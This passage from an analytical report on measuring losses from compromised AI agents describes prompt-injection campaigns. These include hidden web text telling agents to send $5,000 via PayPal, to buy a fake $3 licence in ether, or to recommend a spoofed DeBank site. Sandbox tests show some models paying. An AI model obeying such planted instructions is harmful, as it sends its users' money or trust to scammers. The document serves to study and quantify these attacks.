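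A company can also disclose an incident in detail without making clear whether an agent was involved, as Binance did after the October theft. Companies write these disclosures to reassure customers and investors, who care much more about whether the money is safe than about what type of software the attackers used.

### Planted text and the steps to a loss

Security firms publish far more figures about attacks on agents than police or companies do, but most of their figures count attempts, such as text planted on a web page. Planted text leads to a compromise only if an agent acts on it, and even then the action may not cause a loss.

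In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Its researchers looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Many of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete the files of anyone whose assistant obeyed, but most of these seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking.

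Google found 32% more malicious instructions in the February 2026 archive than in November 2025's. It didn't say how many there were, so the number could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It didn't report any agents obeying the instructions or any victims.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive, along with results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found 31,206 suspicious phrases, of which 15,387 were real instructions to AI systems. The rest were mostly harmless text, such as tutorials about prompt injection. In the archive alone, about eight pages per million contained a real instruction to AI systems.

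More than half of the instructions, 8,469, were meant to make an AI system produce useless output, such as a long list of random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to protect personal information or copyright, or to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets, and the categories Khodayari and colleagues found did not include payment fraud.

They also ran 5,200 trials, in which 13 models were asked to summarise web pages, to test how often the instructions worked. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are weak evidence about theft, because a model that adds nonsense to a summary might still refuse to send money.

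Counts of attempts also depend on the unit. Of the 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted, 1,262 (8%) were the same instruction, to send the user to a particular website and "stop here", repeated across 359 pages of a single site. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* counts what may well be the same site, kassoon.com, as one of its ten incidents.

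Sewani's ten examples came from the security company Forcepoint, which also published them in April 2026. Two involved money. One was a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, with a link and directions for confirming the payment, and the other directed agents to a donation page. Some of the others look much less threatening. One is a request for a poem about corn. Another is a demand for a secret key, but it includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

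Sewani calls the PayPal instruction "a weaponized payload" but doesn't show that any agent followed it or that anyone lost $5,000. A later Forcepoint page describes all ten as "working attacks", but the researchers had shown that the text was on live websites, not that it worked.

Suppose 10,000 agents read the page with the PayPal instruction. Assume that 1% of them would obey it, that one in ten of those could actually make a payment, and that PayPal blocked or reversed half of the payments:

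10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $25,000

Multiplying $5,000 by all 10,000 readings would give $50 million, 2,000 times as much. The assumed rates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and none of them can be estimated from a count of planted instructions.

These searches can also miss successful attacks. They cover public web pages but not the private emails, documents and tampered tools through which an attacker might reach a company's agent. They also look for familiar phrases, which a careful criminal would avoid. ITPro reported a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which hackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI system that screened incoming mail. If an employee then fell for the email, the company would probably record the loss as phishing.

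### A $3 fee becomes a financial loss

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a payment scam that looks more like serious crime. The scammers built a website with documentation for a fake software library and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text on the page told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, either by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a payment in ether, the site displayed a fake licence key. The scammers had linked similar websites to ten code repositories.

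Zscaler names no victims and gives no figure for losses. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the $3 fee, and Zscaler's researchers suggest they may have come from earlier attacks. Some victims could have paid by card, which the wallet would not show. Even a $3 payment wouldn't prove that an agent had paid, because human visitors saw the same offer.

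To test whether agents would pay, the researchers built one that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox, where no real money was at risk. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini paid. These four are 15% of the models tested, but the share of agents in use that would pay could be much higher or lower, depending on which models people use and what limits they set. Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact", although it came from a sandbox.

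In a second campaign, scammers imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. They used hidden text to instruct AI systems to recommend the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine under some conditions, but none did when the researchers also gave them the real site. The page contained no payment request, so a loss would have required at least one more step, such as a user entering a password there.

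Zscaler described the two campaigns as "attempting to trick an AI agent", but SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, and that of Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, suggested that agents had paid. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, then stated that the campaigns had resulted in "financial losses" and that "the harm is realized, not just potential". The AI system that wrote the entry may have taken headlines like these literally. Zscaler's findings support classing the campaigns as a hazard, but the monitor lists them as an incident.

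Some agents may have paid, but it would take more than 333,000 payments of $3 to reach $1 million. The scam matters mainly as a warning, because scammers could use the same method to charge much more.

### The $2.3 billion claim

An article circulating online claims that the security company Recorded Future documented $2.3 billion in direct losses from prompt injection in 2025. It cites a "2025 AI Threat Intelligence Report" and says losses rose 340% from 2024. If the total were correct, anyone estimating the damage would already have a worldwide figure for the main method of attacking agents.

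The original report cannot be found. Recorded Future may have published the figure elsewhere, perhaps in its annual review, *State of Security* (2026), or in research for paying customers. Without the source, nobody can check what the company counted or whether it produced the figure at all.

A report that Recorded Future published a few months later, in March, makes the claim harder to believe. *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) contains no loss total and refers to "the first agentic data breach" as something still to come. It also presents customer-service agents issuing thousands of fraudulent refunds as a possible future attack, while the online article claims that criminals had already taken about $230 million from retail banks by manipulating their customer-service chatbots. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a fraudulent payment is not a data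 breach. Still, if Recorded Future had documented billions in losses, it would have had good reason to mention them in a report warning executives about the same risk.

The article's own figures raise more doubts. A 340% increase to $2.3 billion implies losses of about $520 million in 2024, when far fewer companies had agents that could move money. The article attributes $1.1 billion of the 2025 total to financial services, but its main examples add up to only $457 million.

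The same percentages appear elsewhere with different meanings. *State of AI Security 2026*, a report by the security vendor AstraBastion, gives 340% as the increase in prompt injection attacks, while the article uses it for the increase in money lost. The report also gives 67% as the share of companies where employees use AI tools without approval, while in the article it is the share of incidents that hit customer-service chatbots and trading systems. This may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that one source copied the other. But anyone who found both might mistakenly think that two independent studies had confirmed the same trend.

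An estimator should not use the $2.3 billion, even as an upper limit, because the number can't be traced and the true loss could be larger or smaller.

Smaller claims can be just as hard to trace. CIO Influence published a vendor's finding that simple prompts had caused 35% of real AI security incidents, some with losses above $100,000, but it identified no victims. ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025*, a summary on a security news aggregator, reports that someone drained $175,000 from an AI-controlled cryptocurrency wallet with a prompt written in Morse code. This could well be a real loss from a compromised agent. A researcher with the wallet's address could check the sum on the blockchain in minutes, but the summary doesn't give the address or the owner's name.

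### Losses with a victim, a sum and a first-hand source

Other people can properly check a reported loss only if it has a named victim, a sum and a first-hand source. There must also be evidence that an outsider compromised an agent. The table applies these tests to the cases most likely to pass them.

| Case | Named victim | Sum lost | First-hand source | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
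| Theft from Binance | Yes | About $6.34 billion, before any recovery | Binance | Unclear, because the AI tool may not have been an agent |
| Hijacked coding assistant | No | Not published | Mandiant | Yes |
| Morse-code prompt | No | $175,000 | None, only ThreatCluster's summary | Apparently |
| Fake $3 licence | No | None shown | Zscaler | Only in tests |
| $5,000 PayPal instruction | No | None shown | Sewani | None shown |

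None of these cases passes every test. Mandiant provides the best evidence of a compromise but reported no sum. The largest sum comes from Binance, but the compromise in that case is in doubt. Cases that would pass may exist in court files, company accounts or statements by the owners of cryptocurrency agents, so the table doesn't show that verified losses are zero worldwide.

Each case that passed would raise the minimum for total losses. If the owner of the Morse-code wallet came forward and blockchain records confirmed the sum, total losses from compromised agents would be at least $175,000, less anything the owner got back. If investigators established that the attackers had hijacked an agent at Binance, the minimum for losses involving an agent would rise to about $3.5 billion, even if Binance recovered all the frozen assets.

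A list of reported incidents, however long, can't set an upper limit on total losses because it leaves out those that victims didn't notice or didn't disclose. Its average loss is also unrepresentative because journalists and security firms pick out large or unusual cases, so multiplying that average by an estimated number of incidents would probably give a total that is much too high. The list also can't show whether agents are becoming safer without a measure of exposure.

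## Counting a loss twice, and estimating the losses on no list

Every list of incidents leaves some out, so an estimator will want to combine several, but the same incident often appears more than once. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) started with 84,631 reports of US data breaches from 2008 to 2021. They removed 46,207 duplicates, such as reports of one breach to several states, which left 38,424 breaches. They then compared these with a federal list of healthcare breaches and found 730 that the main database had missed. The two sources gave different numbers of exposed records in 7,372 cases. They kept the higher number each time, which makes the total too high if some of those numbers were mistakes.

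The database already grouped reports of the same breach. Reports of losses from compromised agents rarely come grouped by incident, and each party to an incident may describe a different part of it.

### The Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and find potential customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept their customer records. In August 2025, attackers used these connections to steal data from hundreds of companies.

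The attackers stole Drift's credentials without hijacking the AI. Clari/Salesloft, the company that sells Drift, summarises Mandiant's investigation of the attack on its security page, *Trust Center*. Mandiant found that the attackers got into the account where Salesloft stored its code between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the access tokens that connected customers' Drift accounts to other services. In Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export Salesforce records, which they searched for more passwords and keys.

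The attackers sent their requests with a Python program, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they gave the chat agent any instructions. Under the case definition, the breach therefore doesn't count toward losses from compromised agents. But a hijacked agent with the same access could expose just as many companies, and their reports would overlap in the same way.

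Counts of the victims differ by source. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Salesloft said it had notified everyone affected but gave no number. It had more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2025), but not all of them used Drift. The attackers claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies (Dissent, 2025, *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*), but they were demanding ransoms and had reason to exaggerate. A public tracker, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, lists 31 companies that published statements, less than 5% of Google's figure. Many of the 31 sell security products, so they are not a typical sample.

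The breach also exposed customers of some victims. Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, found that the attackers had copied the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare searched the text for credentials, replaced 104 access tokens and warned the customers concerned. The security company Sophos (2025) believed its own systems were unaffected, but another affected company held support data on 20 Sophos customers. If Salesloft, Cloudflare and a Cloudflare customer each report an incident, a database could record one breach as three.

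The supplier's list can also be too short. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found that the attackers might have had access to one of its email accounts.

Removing duplicate reports should not remove separate costs. Dynatrace, another affected software company, brought in outside experts for its own investigation, and a total should include that cost as well as the cost of Salesloft's investigation. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a proposed class action against Salesloft and one of its customers over the exposure of more than 72,000 people's data. By contrast, if each defendant in that case reported the full amount claimed as its potential loss, adding the two figures would count the same harm twice.

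### Insurance, compensation and share prices

The company in the earlier example lost $95,000 through its payments agent and received $50,000 from its insurer. If it reports $95,000 to a survey and the insurer reports $50,000 in claims, the two figures add up to $145,000. If the company reports only the $45,000 that insurance didn't cover, they add up to the correct $95,000. A survey therefore has to specify whether respondents should report losses before or after insurance. The difference can be large. Coalition reported that 64% of the claims it closed in 2025 left the policyholder with no out-of-pocket loss.

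Compensation can also be counted twice. Anderson and colleagues class it as a direct loss to the company that pays it, such as a bank that refunds customers after thieves empty their accounts. This works as long as the estimator doesn't also count the refunded money as the customers' loss. Anderson and colleagues class fines as direct losses too. The Home Office method instead treats such payments as transfers with no net cost to society, according to *Analysis of the full costs of cyber security breaches*, a review for the British government by Heyburn, Whitehead and colleagues (2020).

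A settlement also can't be used as a measure of the harm. Alkarmi and colleagues estimated how many extra cases of identity theft followed a large breach and what each cost the victim in money, time and healthcare. Even their low estimates were 5 times the settlements for the 2009 breach at the payment processor Heartland and 16 times those for the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. For the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, they estimated the harm at $263.8 million to $1.72 billion, compared with a settlement of up to $700 million. Adding the full settlement to the low estimate would give about $964 million, more than three times that estimate.

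A fall in a company's share price overlaps with almost everything else the company loses. Investors sell because they expect fines, compensation and lost customers, so adding those costs to the fall in share value counts them twice. Heyburn and colleagues describe a British survey that listed lost share value alongside all three, and they criticise its categories because they overlap. The price may also have fallen for unrelated reasons. An estimator can use either the fall in share value or the company's separate costs, but not both.

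Company accounts can spread one cost over two years. The British broadband company TalkTalk reported £42 million in exceptional costs after a cyberattack, including free upgrades for customers. Heyburn and colleagues note that the company had set aside some of the money in one financial year to pay bills in the next. Anyone who added the first year's provision to the second year's payments would count those bills twice.

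### A ledger for one breach

The companies' accounts of the Drift breach give no costs, so the sums below are invented. Suppose thieves steal a chat agent's tokens from its supplier, copy the records of one client company, and use those records to steal $300,000 from that company's customers.

| Entry | Naive sum | Corrected sum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's investigation | $500,000 | $500,000 | Resources used up |
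| Client's investigation | $200,000 | $200,000 | Separate work |
| Client's investigation, as reported by the supplier | $200,000 | $0 | Already counted |
| Insurer's payment to the client | $150,000 | $0 | Covers part of the client's $200,000 |
| Money stolen from the client's customers | $300,000 | $300,000 | Direct loss |
| Supplier's compensation to those customers | $100,000 | $0 | Covers part of the stolen $300,000 |
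| Supplier's fine | $250,000 | $0 | Transfer to the government |
| Fall in the supplier's share value | $850,000 | $0 | Reflects its investigation, compensation and fine |
| **Total** | **$2,550,000** | **$1,000,000** | |

Adding up each party's net loss is a good way to check the total. The supplier loses $850,000, the insurer $150,000, the client $50,000 and the client's customers $200,000, which comes to $1.25 million. Subtracting the government's $250,000 gain gives $1 million again.

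Even with a corrected ledger, totals for different causes can still overlap, as in the Binance example.

### Using the overlap to estimate what is missing

The number of duplicates helps estimate how many incidents are on no list. If two lists compiled in different ways contain mostly the same incidents, they probably include most of the incidents that occurred. If they have few in common, there are probably many more that neither list includes.

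Biologists use this idea to count animals with a method called capture–recapture, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. The tagged share of the second group is an estimate of the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

Suppose an insurer has a list of 120 compromised agents and a security company has a list of 80, with 24 incidents on both. Together they contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents. The insurer's list includes 24 of the security company's 80, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is:

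120 × 80 / 24 = 400

About 224 incidents would then be on neither list. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of 391 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280 to 500. That interval reflects only chance variation, and the estimate can be much further off if the method's assumptions are wrong.

Researchers have used the same approach to estimate the extent of modern slavery in the UK, from lists kept by police forces, local authorities, charities and government bodies. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) reproduces the data, in which two of the 15 possible pairs of lists had no victims in common. The simple formula gives no answer for such a pair, because it would mean dividing by zero.

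### When the estimate goes wrong

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out the standard assumptions. The population is closed, meaning both lists draw on the same fixed set of cases. Every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and appearing on one list does not change its chance of appearing on the other. Nobody makes mistakes when matching the lists.

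Publicity breaks the assumption of equal chances because well-known incidents are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither. The overlap then makes the lists look more complete than they are. Suppose 20 of the 24 shared incidents were major news stories that both lists were certain to include. That leaves 100 lesser-known incidents on the first list, 60 on the second and 4 on both. The estimate for lesser-known incidents is 100 × 60 / 4 = 1,500, and adding the 20 major ones gives 1,520, almost four times the original 400.

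Separating famous incidents from obscure ones therefore helps, but it leaves very few matches. One match fewer would raise the estimate from 1,500 to 2,000, and one more would lower it to 1,200.

Lists that share a source cause a similar problem. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both rely on news articles, so one widely read story can put an incident in both, and the estimate from comparing them would probably be too low. Specialised lists have the opposite effect. If an insurer mostly records stolen money and a security company mostly records attacks on software, their lists will share few incidents even if each is nearly complete in its own field, and the estimate will be too high.

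Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how much the choice of lists matters when counting the actions of AI agents. Theodoro interrupted the systems that delivered two activity logs, so that both lost records at the same time, and then estimated the true number of actions. When the estimate also drew on a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left their environment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. With the two activity logs alone, it did so in only 10. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. For losses, the equivalent would be to compare a press database with bank or insurance records instead of with another press database.

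Matching errors can move the estimate either way. If the estimator overlooked 8 of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600. Wrongly matching 8 pairs of different incidents would reduce it to 300. The Drift breach would be easy to mismatch because one list might record a single breach at Salesloft and another might record separate breaches at Cloudflare and Dynatrace. The estimator has to decide whether to count breaches or affected companies before comparing the lists. A shared incident number would make the matching much easier.

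Matching records incorrectly may distort an estimate without leaving any sign in the result. In one set of Theodoro's tests, with simulated gaps in the logs, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers. Because different actions can have the same effect, the figure fell to 40% when Theodoro matched records by what each action had done, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

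Both lists also have to use the same definition of an incident and cover the same period. If 40 of the insurer's 120 incidents were accidents, which the security company does not record, the estimate for attacks should be 80 × 80 / 24, or about 267, instead of 400. If one list covered January to September and the other April to December, incidents in the first or last three months of the year could appear on only one list, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

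Incidents that nobody notices cannot appear on either list, so the estimate of 400 excludes them. It covers only incidents that could have been listed, whether or not they were.

Even a perfect estimate of the number of incidents does not give their total cost. Suppose the 176 listed incidents cost $500,000 each on average, or $88 million. Assigning the same average to the 224 missing incidents would add $112 million. But small losses are less likely to attract attention, and if the missing incidents cost only $20,000 each, they would add about $4.5 million. A single concealed theft of $200 million would exceed either figure, and the overlap between the lists would not reveal whether one had occurred.

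## Costs that fall on people who were not attacked

Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent that plans a haulage company's deliveries, and a bakery that relies on the company has no flour for two days. The bakery loses two days of sales, although it had no say in choosing or securing the agent. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost that some people's choices impose on others.

An externality differs from an indirect loss, which has no single victim and arises because a type of crime exists. The bakery's loss comes from one particular attack, so an estimator should count it with that incident. If other firms read about the attack and pay staff to check their own agents' work, they bear a defence cost that no record of the incident will include.

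Compromised agents can produce at least four kinds of externality.

| Kind | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm passed along a supply chain | The bakery runs out of flour | The attacked firm's customers and suppliers |
| Harm to people whose data or accounts the agent held | A thief opens credit accounts with leaked customer records | The customers |
| Defence costs | Staff approve every payment an agent makes | Firms that use agents, attacked or not |
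| Lost trust | A firm keeps entering invoices by hand although an agent would be cheaper | The firm and its customers |

Firms choose to pay for approvals or to keep working by hand, but they do so because criminals attack agents and other firms' weak security makes those attacks worthwhile.

### Price changes that only move money

When an attack raises prices, sellers gain some of what buyers lose. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 rolls of packaging film a week at $80 each and sells them for $100. An attack on its agents stops production for a week. Its competitors, who normally sell 5,000 rolls a week at the same price, make 600 extra rolls at an average cost of $105 each because of overtime. They also raise the price of all their film to $110. The customers who would have bought the other 400 rolls, which they valued at $105 each on average, go without.

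| Party | Calculation | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 5,600 rolls × $10 extra, plus 400 rolls × $5 of lost value | −$58,000 |
| Competitors | 5,000 rolls × $10, plus 600 rolls × $5 | +$53,000 |
| Attacked factory | 1,000 rolls × $20 of lost profit | −$20,000 |
| Society | | −$25,000 |

An estimator who asked only the factory and the buyers would find losses of $78,000, more than three times the $25,000 cost to society. That cost consists of $15,000 in extra production costs and $10,000 for the film that nobody made.

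Sometimes the extra business itself does harm. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two unattacked emergency departments near a group of hospitals hit by a month-long ransomware attack. Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Patients waited longer, and more of them left without being seen. The longer waits were a real external cost because they benefited nobody.

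### Customers of the firms hit by NotPetya

The most detailed evidence on supply chains comes from an attack that did not involve AI. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, through software that companies in Ukraine used to file taxes. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and stopped many of them from operating normally for three to four weeks.

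In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. These companies reported costs of $1.8 billion. The researchers then used a database of business relationships to find 233 of the companies' customers and 320 of their suppliers.

The study compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that had no link to the eight companies. For example, it might compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk to one that used a different shipping company. The customers had done nothing to bring on the attack, and the two groups' profits had followed similar trends before 2017, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to NotPetya.

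Customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms. The median firm earned about 5% of its assets, so the drop was about a quarter of a typical year's profit. Profits fell by 2.9% of assets for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the attacked company's industry, and did not fall for those with five or more. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Affected customers borrowed more and paid higher interest rates, but did not cut jobs or investment.

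The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of roughly 0.1% to 2.5% of assets. Some comparison firms may have taken business from the affected customers, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the loss to the economy.

The dollar estimate is even weaker. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, four times the costs of the eight companies, and called this conservative. But their published averages imply that the customers' combined assets were about $9.1 trillion, and 1.3% of that is $118 billion. The researchers apparently took 1.3% of the customers' profits instead, which gives $7.3 billion using the same averages. The $118 billion is surely too high, because their method gives small and large customers equal weight, and the large ones own most of the assets but probably lost a smaller share of them. The evidence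 that NotPetya hurt customers is good, but it doesn't establish that they lost four times as much as the companies it hit.

Gofman (2020), who discussed the study at a conference, listed three ways an attack can spread between firms: lost sales, trade credit, and connected computer systems. Agents could make the third more important, because one firm's purchasing agent may read and act on messages from another firm's sales agent.

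### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

In September 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* gives the Centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* reported that the Centre attributed more than half of the cost to JLR and the rest to suppliers and downstream businesses, which puts their combined share below £950 million.

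This estimate came from a model, not from a comparison with firms that the attack did not affect. JLR had not described the attack in detail, so the Centre had to make assumptions. It based the expected recovery time on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid-19 lockdown. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, praised the Centre for publishing its reasoning quickly but noted that it would need to check its first estimates as more data appeared.

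JLR later said that the attack had cost it £260 million, according to ORX, which tracks companies' operational losses. The Centre put JLR's loss at £950 million or more. JLR's figure may leave out the profit on cars it did not build, and the Centre may have counted as lost some cars that JLR built and sold later.

NotPetya mainly hurt customers of the companies it hit, because those companies sold things other businesses needed immediately, such as shipping. The JLR attack mainly hurt suppliers, because JLR buys parts from thousands of firms and someone who wants a new car can usually wait or choose another make. Some small suppliers depended almost entirely on JLR for their income, as Hallam (2025) reported in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*. The Centre warned that insurance usually covers losses when a supplier fails but may not when a major buyer stops ordering.

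The two estimates don't support a standard multiplier for harm to other firms, because those firms lost four times as much as the attacked firms in one estimate and less than the attacked firm in the other. An agent that stops taking orders would mostly hurt customers, while one that stops placing orders would mostly hurt suppliers.

Adding up losses along a supply chain can also count the same output twice. Suppose a car sells for £50,000 and contains £30,000 worth of parts. If the carmaker reports a lost sale of £50,000 and its suppliers report lost sales of £30,000, the total is £80,000, although only £50,000 of output was lost. Each firm should subtract the costs it avoided, including the £30,000 the carmaker did not spend on parts. The total should also exclude the government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee for JLR. It was a promise to repay lenders if JLR could not, and it helped firms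 survive losses that the estimate already included.

### People whose data or accounts the agent held

An email agent may read messages from hundreds of people who have never heard of it. If an attacker makes the agent forward those messages, the senders bear some of the risk of fraud, although only the agent's owner decided how much access to give it.

Lawsuits can shift part of this cost back to the owner. Surnow notes that after a ransomware attack on the payments company Change Healthcare, several government bodies sued it for failing to protect consumers' data. Such compensation reduces the externality but not the harm, and it can fall far short of the losses, as it did after the Heartland breach.

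Someone who loses money from an agent-managed account is more likely to notice than someone whose data leaked, and can at least identify the agent's owner. A person whose details leaked from a stranger's inbox may have nobody to sue.

### When reviewing every action costs more than it saves

Many firms have a person check what their agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents built on Claude and found that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and the data covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Still, it suggests that supervision was taking a lot of staff time, most of it at firms that nobody was attacking.

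In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) estimated the cost of following security experts' advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. If each of the 180 million American adults online had spent a minute a day on this, and their time was worth $14.50 an hour (twice the minimum wage), the cost would have been $15.9 billion a year. That is about 265 times the annual phishing losses, which Herley and Florêncio had estimated at $60 million. Herley concluded that people who ignored the advice were behaving rationally.

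Reviewing agents' actions can cost more than the losses it prevents. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, and a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each. Review then costs $500,000 a year. Without it, attackers would compromise the agents ten times a year and take $20,000 each time. Review prevents 80% of these losses, or $160,000 a year.

- Cost of review: 1,000,000 × $0.50 = $500,000
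- Losses without review: 10 × $20,000 = $200,000
- Losses prevented: 80% of $200,000 = $160,000

The company spends $340,000 more than it saves, even before counting the work that waits for approval.

Reviewing fewer actions may solve the problem. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show that an action is worth reviewing only if the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the cost of the review. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If the company in this example reviewed only that share, or 8,000 actions, at three minutes each, it would pay $24,000. If those actions accounted for 90% of potential losses and reviewers still stopped 80% of those losses, the company would avoid $144,000 in losses.

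The 90% figure is optimistic because a hijacked agent can do harm through a series of steps that look routine, such as opening a file and then loading a web page whose address contains the file's contents. Xu and colleagues tested selective review on 1,000 records of coding agents' work and found that it cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. However, they calculated those losses from rules they had written, because insurers do not yet have a claims history for agents.

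Review also catches ordinary mistakes, so only part of its cost is due to attacks. When Anthropic analysed 500,000 cases in which people interrupted its coding agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Suspected attacks were not among the main reasons. Counting all review time as a cost of defending against compromised agents would therefore greatly exaggerate that cost.

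### Losses may be low because of the review

The company that reviews everything would record only $40,000 in losses because its review prevents the rest. Judging by that figure alone, it might conclude that it spends more than twelve times too much on review. It needs to know what it would lose without any review. The example's figure for that loss, $200,000, assumes that attackers would not change their behaviour.

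Attackers would probably try more often without review, because an attack that usually succeeds is more attractive than one that usually fails. Review pays for itself if abandoning it would raise annual losses above $540,000, which would take more than 27 successful attacks a year instead of ten. The company would record $40,000 in losses whether or not review deters attacks, so its records cannot show whether it does.

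The objection that losses may be low because of the precautions is weaker against Herley's calculation. Most people ignored the advice about web addresses and phishing losses stayed low anyway, so the advice can't have been the main reason. Review of agents is much more common than following that advice was, and it could be preventing a great deal of damage.

Switching off review for a random sample of low-value actions would show how many attacks review had been stopping, but not how many it had been deterring, because attackers would not know which actions were unreviewed. Comparing industries with different review rules would come closer to measuring deterrence, although those industries would also differ in other ways.

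### Can anyone measure lost trust?

The NotPetya study offers one measurement of lost trust. Within six months of the attack, affected customers had formed 13% to 15% more relationships with alternative suppliers than comparison firms had. In the following year, they were more likely to stop dealing with the supplier NotPetya had hit. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to those suppliers' damaged reputations.

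When customers switch suppliers, most of the loss is a transfer, since one supplier loses the business that another gains. The net cost is the work of finding and testing a new supplier. A customer that ends up with two suppliers is also better protected next time. Lost trust in agents would cost more if it led firms to stop automating work altogether.

Researchers could measure these costs by comparing exposed firms with unexposed ones. Suppose criminals hijack one vendor's payment agents at a few companies, and newspapers report it. The exposed firms are the vendor's other customers, which were not attacked, and the unexposed firms are companies that buy their agents from other vendors.

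| | Invoices handled by agents before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed firms | 30% | 27% | −3 points |
| Unexposed firms | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Difference | | | −9 points |

Use of agents at the exposed firms fell by 3 points, but without the incident it would probably have grown by 6 points, as it did at other firms, so the estimated effect is a fall of 9 points. If the exposed firms process 10 million invoices a year and an agent saves $2 on each one it handles, that fall costs them 900,000 × $2 = $1.8 million a year.

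News of the incident may also have reduced the use of agents at unexposed firms, which would make this estimate too low. If unexposed firms would otherwise have reached 40%, the incident reduced use by 13 points at exposed firms and by 4 points at unexposed ones, but the comparison would show a reduction of only 9 points. Researchers could look for firms that were unlikely to have heard about the incident, perhaps in another country, but those firms may have been adopting agents at a different pace anyway. Researchers would also need to count every agent a firm uses, so that they don't mistake a switch to another vendor for a return to manual work.

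Some of the loss of trust may also be justified. If attackers would have taken $1 million a year through the agents, firms that stopped using them gave up $1.8 million in savings but avoided that $1 million loss, so the net cost is only $0.8 million.

The comparison is feasible for a sudden, well-publicised incident with a clear group of exposed firms. It won't capture general unease that built up over years and affected everyone, which may be the larger cost.

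### Why owners and vendors spend too little

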